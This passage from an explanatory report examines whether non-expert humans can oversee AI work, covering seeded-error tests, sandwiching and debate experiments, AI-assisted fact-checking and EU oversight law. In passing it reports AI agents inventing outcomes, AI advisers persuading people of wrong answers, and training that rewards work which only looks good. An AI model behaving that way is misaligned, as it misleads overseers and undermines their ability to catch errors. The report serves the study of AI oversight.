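The tester mixes the flawed items with sound ones in random order, without telling the reviewer which are which. For each item, the reviewer gives a verdict, an estimate of the probability that the verdict is right, and the reason for any rejection. The tester needs the reason because a reviewer who rejects a flawed item over a harmless detail has not found the flaw. Sessions should be short, because Kaufman and Murali found in a pilot that people began to lose attention after ten items.

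If the test takes place during normal work, someone must remove the seeded items before anyone uses them. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious patient names and kept them out of the official results.

Missed flaws and false alarms need separate scores. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71, but he did not measure false alarms.

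The remaining score is discrimination, which shows whether the employer can make use of the reviewer's confidence. In this hypothetical test, a reviewer judges 20 flawed items and 40 sound ones:

| Approvals counted | Flawed items approved | Sound items approved | *m/a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Only those with at least 90% confidence | 1 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 0.1 |

This reviewer's confident approvals are much more informative than the rest, so the employer could rely on those and send the others to an expert.

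### How many flaws the test needs

Catching every seeded flaw does not prove that a reviewer catches all flaws. If the reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* flaws in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is:

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Seeded flaws, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
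|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 30% for a test with 14 flaws and 8% for one with 59. The same formula applies to false rejections, with the number of sound items in place of the number of flaws.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed replies. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one of them sent at least one flawed reply. Four flawed replies per doctor were enough to show that the group was unreliable, but too few to show that the one doctor who sent none was reliable. Someone who misses half of all flaws will still catch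 all four about 6% of the time.

How large a test should be depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches all 14 seeded flaws and approves all the sound work. If 5% of items are flawed before review, only about 1% of approved items will be flawed, even if the reviewer's true miss rate is 19%. If 40% are flawed before review, about 11% of approved items will be flawed at that miss rate, and a larger test would be worthwhile.

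It is hard to make a test both large and realistic. If only 5% of the items are flawed, a test with 59 flaws needs 1,180 items. Making half of them flawed cuts this to 118, but the reviewer may then be more alert than usual. Seeding flaws slowly into normal work avoids this problem, and Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks. But it is slow, and each of their radiologists saw an average of only eight test cases in nine months. Combining reviewers' results produces a result sooner, though a good group average can hide one very poor reviewer.

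### Flaws that are too easy or badly made

Airports already use seeded errors on a large scale. Many countries require a system that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that security officers at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

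Fifty-one officers rated a sample of the images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore think the scores probably overstate how many real threats officers would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The conditions may have been very different, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a test score as the detection rate in real work. The scores are more useful for comparing people, since officers who detect more projected threats also do better in a certification test.

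A reviewer's score depends heavily on which flaws the test includes. Among the functions with published figures, the share of incorrect assertions that the programmers caught ranged from 10% to 82%, so a tester could make the same people look incompetent or quite capable. An employer who wants to compare reviewers needs to give them equally difficult tests, and separate scores for each kind of flaw are more useful than one total.

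Seeding an error cleanly is also difficult. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, to test whether AI checkers detected the omission. They failed in 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The supposedly sound items may also have flaws. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A tester who used such notes as sound items would mark reviewers down for false alarms when they had found real errors.

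### Reviewers who expect a test

Reviewers may check more carefully when they know they are being tested, so an employer can tell them that tests take place without saying when. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to ensure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

Regular tests may improve detection as well as measure it, but perhaps only for the kinds of flaw they include. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. The researchers then added screens that always contained a target and showed the students where it was. When these added targets were all Ts, the students got better at finding Ts in the ordinary screens but no better at finding Os. A reviewer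 who often sees seeded calculation errors might similarly get better at finding those and still miss a biased sample, so their test scores would rise faster than their general ability to find flaws.

Even seeded tests may not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

### Errors nobody thought to seed

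A test covers only the kinds of flaw that its author knows about. The author can easily overlook omissions, because there is no wrong sentence or figure to plant. Of the 100 errors in Litvak's test, seven were missed by every AI system, and all seven were omissions. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies caught omissions about as often as other errors. But an employer can learn whether a particular reviewer notices omissions only by including some in the test.

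An employer can look for unexpected flaws by having an expert thoroughly check a random sample of the work that reviewers have approved. This also directly measures the share of approved work that is flawed, so the employer doesn't need to estimate *p*, *m* and *a*. If the expert finds no flaws in a sample of 59 items, the 95% upper bound on the share of flawed items is 5%, provided the expert would have recognised any flaw.

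## What the findings imply for relying on non-expert overseers of AI

Testing a reviewer with seeded errors takes an expert's time, which organisations usually hope to save by using non-experts. Many will therefore have to decide whether to rely on a non-expert's approval without having measured how reliable it is.

### The case for using non-experts

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Some AI work is also easy to check. A manager who asked for a list of overdue invoices can open ten of them and check whether they are overdue, even if she could not have written the code. She may also know things an outside expert doesn't, such as which customers have permission to pay late.

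Experts are also scarce. The researchers who graded the students' shopping-list programs needed about an hour for each set of short functions, which an agent can write in minutes. If all AI work had to wait for an expert, people would probably use much of it unreviewed.

A non-expert with a good AI assistant might review as well as an expert without one. Researchers have been testing versions of this idea since 2022.

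### The case against using them

To find some flaws in AI-generated code and analysis, a reviewer needs much of the knowledge required to do the work properly. The reviewer has to already know to test the "/safedir" function with a path containing "..", and can't tell from a notebook's 90% accuracy that the agent invented the outcomes. A sudoku, by comparison, is easy to check because its rules fit in a sentence and any mistake is visible on the page.

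Experiments show that a reviewer's approval can be weak evidence of correctness. When the programmers who judged assertions approved one, the odds that it was wrong fell by only about a third, and their confidence did not help identify which approvals were wrong.

However, those programmers had little help beyond an explanation of the assertion, so their results don't show whether a non-expert with better assistance could do the job.

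### Supervising an AI that knows more than you do

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether non-experts can oversee AI. Researchers choose a task that an AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get good work out of the AI, using any tools or procedures but without the experts' help. At the end, the experts grade the result.

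For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give sound medical advice without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors would then judge the advice. Cotra was mainly interested in future AI systems that outperform every human expert, leaving nobody able to grade their work. But the non-experts in such an experiment are also in much the same position as a manager who receives an AI-written analysis today.

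A commenter on Cotra's post compared the problem to a business owner getting a contract from a lawyer, when the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know the business. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract. In practice, owners sign contracts they can't fully judge because they rely on the lawyer's training, reputation and legal liability. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so its user has less reason to trust work they can't fully judge.

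### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test of the idea at the AI company Anthropic. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, some at professional level. Another five answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an unreliable language model and another 100 without it, and none could search the web.

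| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than the model alone or people alone, but well short of the experts. Some of their tactics would also suit a reviewer. On the story questions, participants asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, then searched the text for it. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies.

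The experiment had only four people per task after Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group, who scored 84% or 89% without help and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Reviewers rarely get that feedback, although the participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

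Using the model moved participants from slight underconfidence to slight overconfidence on the exam questions, but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy on the story questions. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those 84 answers were right.

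### Debates between AI advisers

Another form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Everyone chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

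| Experiment | Type of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The 16-point gain in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks, because participants started below chance; the researchers had deliberately included many who held a wrong belief about the topic. If debate had only confused participants into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise alone would account for more than half of the gain.

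The single-adviser setup is closer to ordinary practice, in which a reviewer questions the AI that did the work. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who began with the right answer kept it in only 49% of sessions with an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and people who began with the wrong answer changed sides in 75% of those sessions.

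Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also found that people were overconfident both after a debate and after hearing a single adviser. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than always answering 50%, and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse.

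Confidence was more useful in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Of the people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Non-experts' confidence can therefore be informative in some conditions, but about a quarter of these confident judgements were still wrong.

People can also judge a debate on poor grounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classified the reasons people gave for their judgments in debates about stories. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 86 of 186 (46%) for all other reasons. Most judges relied on weaker grounds, such as who had the opportunity, and no type of reasoning protected them from the biases in the experiment.

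### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Fact-checking is closer to real oversight because the statements come from an AI that people use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The researchers recruited the raters online without testing their fact-checking skill. Individual raters were right 75% of the time, and an AI checker 88%.

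The AI checker was right on 60% of the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 71%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Non-experts can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are overall, if it can identify the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

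The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% without help, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had judged wrongly. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help). Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, much like a one-round debate, did not help.

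As raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 83% and the evidence stopped helping them. By then, also seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. An organisation that gives its reviewers an assistant would therefore need to retest whether the assistant helps as they improve.

### Why the gains may not carry over to code and analysis

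People in all of these experiments got a clear question with a known answer, and usually a short list of options. But the hard part of reviewing a loyalty-scheme analysis is thinking to ask who joined the scheme. The tactics may not transfer to such reviews either. Anyone can search a story for a quotation, but a person who doesn't understand file paths can't confirm an assistant's claim about one.

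*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges instead of people. One model proposed a solution and another agreed or disagreed with it. Debate helped the judge in both pairings of models on the logic puzzles but in only one of three on the programming problems. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

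The critic model helped only when it was better than the judge model at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less after reading a critique. A non-expert who can't check a criticism of the code might be in the same position, though nobody has shown that people behave like these models. A single independent critique worked about as well as a full debate, so a reviewer could ask a different model for one.

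*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to help non-experts direct software development. Its system breaks a vague request for a website into simple choices, lets the user answer "don't know", and turns the answers into a requirements document. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the documents met 55% of the user's intended requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 54%. But Google's coding tool scored 46% without asking any questions, so much of that improvement comes from using a weak baseline.

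An AI also played the users in that test. Only one real non-expert took part, and worked through ten cases. Zhou and colleagues mainly measured whether the documents specified the right things. A non-expert can't tell from that whether the resulting code is secure. They also say their method is not meant for safety-critical work.

### Approvals that train later models

AI companies train many models partly on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely. If raters consistently miss a type of error, training can reward it. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback may reward work that only looks good. Elasky and colleagues say false acceptance does more damage here than false rejection, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

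### How much the evidence can support

The evidence shows that non-experts' approval of AI work often adds little to what one already knew about the AI, though there are several objections even to this conclusion. None of this evidence establishes that most of the work they approve is bad.

Many of the best-known experiments used Codex or GPT-4, so their error rates don't apply to today's tools. But users don't learn statistics by switching to a better model. When Ma and colleagues tested an agent running on a 2026 model, 11 people produced a model that predicted something it had made up, and none of them noticed. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, which makes them hard to supervise.

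Many of the studies had tiny samples, so no single percentage from them deserves much weight. But overreliance also appeared among hundreds of consultants and thousands of people answering questions about films, so small samples are unlikely to explain it. How common overreliance is at work remains unknown, because researchers usually chose tasks that the AI got wrong.

Experiments also leave out many conditions of ordinary work. Participants in the study by Ma and colleagues had half an hour for their main task in a one-to-one session with a researcher. At work they might have had days, colleagues to ask and something at stake. But having something at stake is not enough to prevent mistakes: the consultants' bonuses could depend on how well they did, and radiologists missed many of the cancers inserted into their routine work. Long experience can also make people less careful.

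Colleagues might help a non-expert overseer, but probably not if they lack the same knowledge. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, 63% of people were right after reading a debate, and 62% were right after then discussing it in small groups. When the researchers instead combined people's judgements in a vote weighted by confidence, 65% of the group verdicts were right.

The most serious objection is that the share of reversed code did not rise at the company where AI came to write most of the code. But reversals are a coarse measure, and the people at that company were software developers with automated reviewers, so their results are weak evidence of how a marketing manager working alone would do. Records of review activity can also mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that human comments were more often instructions to an agent when an agent had written the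 change than when a person had, so a large number of comments does not prove that a person evaluated the code.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. This requirement doesn't cover most reviews of code or sales reports, but it shows what lawmakers expect of an overseer.

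Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

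The Act therefore does not let just anyone serve as an overseer. The evidence supports requiring competence more than it supports requiring awareness, since warning the BCG consultants about GPT-4 did not protect them from its wrong answer. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

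### When required oversight gives false reassurance

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. If an algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits, for example, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision, even if that official had no realistic chance of spotting the error.

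Green was writing about government decisions, but a company can create the same false reassurance. If every AI-written report says that a manager has reviewed it, readers will assume the manager could have caught a serious error. They may then check a report less carefully than if it said nobody had reviewed it.

Organisations still have reasons to keep a human overseer. An overseer may stop obvious failures, and someone harmed by a decision needs a person to appeal to. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should review their case. A company could produce such evidence by testing its overseers on work seeded with errors.

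### When a non-expert's approval is defensible

A non-expert's approval is easiest to defend when little depends on their ability to find hidden flaws. These hypothetical examples show what else each kind of work needs:

| AI work | Do errors show in use? | Can someone undo them cheaply? | What is needed besides a non-expert's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen showing meeting-room bookings | Yes, usually the same day | Yes | Nothing |
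| Monthly sales totals | Not always | Yes, until someone acts on them | A comparison with the accounts |
| Email of new prices to 10,000 customers | Yes, but only after it is sent | No | A comparison with the price list before sending |
| Customer login page | Often not | No, if data leaks | A review by a security expert |
| Report that a loyalty scheme raised spending | No | No, once the budget is spent | A review by an analyst |

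If the booking screen shows the wrong room, someone will complain, and the office can go back to a paper list until the AI has fixed it. The approval is weak evidence that the code is correct, but the office doesn't need stronger evidence in this case. Being able to undo a change easily is a safeguard only if people notice the errors.

When errors aren't obvious, an independent test can reveal some of them. The test must not come from the agent that did the work, since an agent can overlook the same thing in both the work and the test, as happened with the AI-written version of `less`. The test also has to cover the flaw. For example, checking sales totals against the accounts doesn't test an explanation of why sales rose.

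Reviewers need to be able to consult an expert when no available test can show whether the work is correct. The organisation should decide in advance which kinds of work always go to an expert, because people often don't recognise what they can't judge, especially after an AI has given them an answer. The expert also needs enough time to examine the work and the authority to stop it.

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social-science studies. When the agents worked without human approval, 72% of the runs had a critical failure. The figure fell to 16% when fixed code did the calculations and researchers had to approve the question, the method and the final paper. Even then, 35% of the runs did not meet the standard for a credible claim about cause and effect, so an analysis like the loyalty-scheme report can still be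 wrong after people with the right training have approved it.
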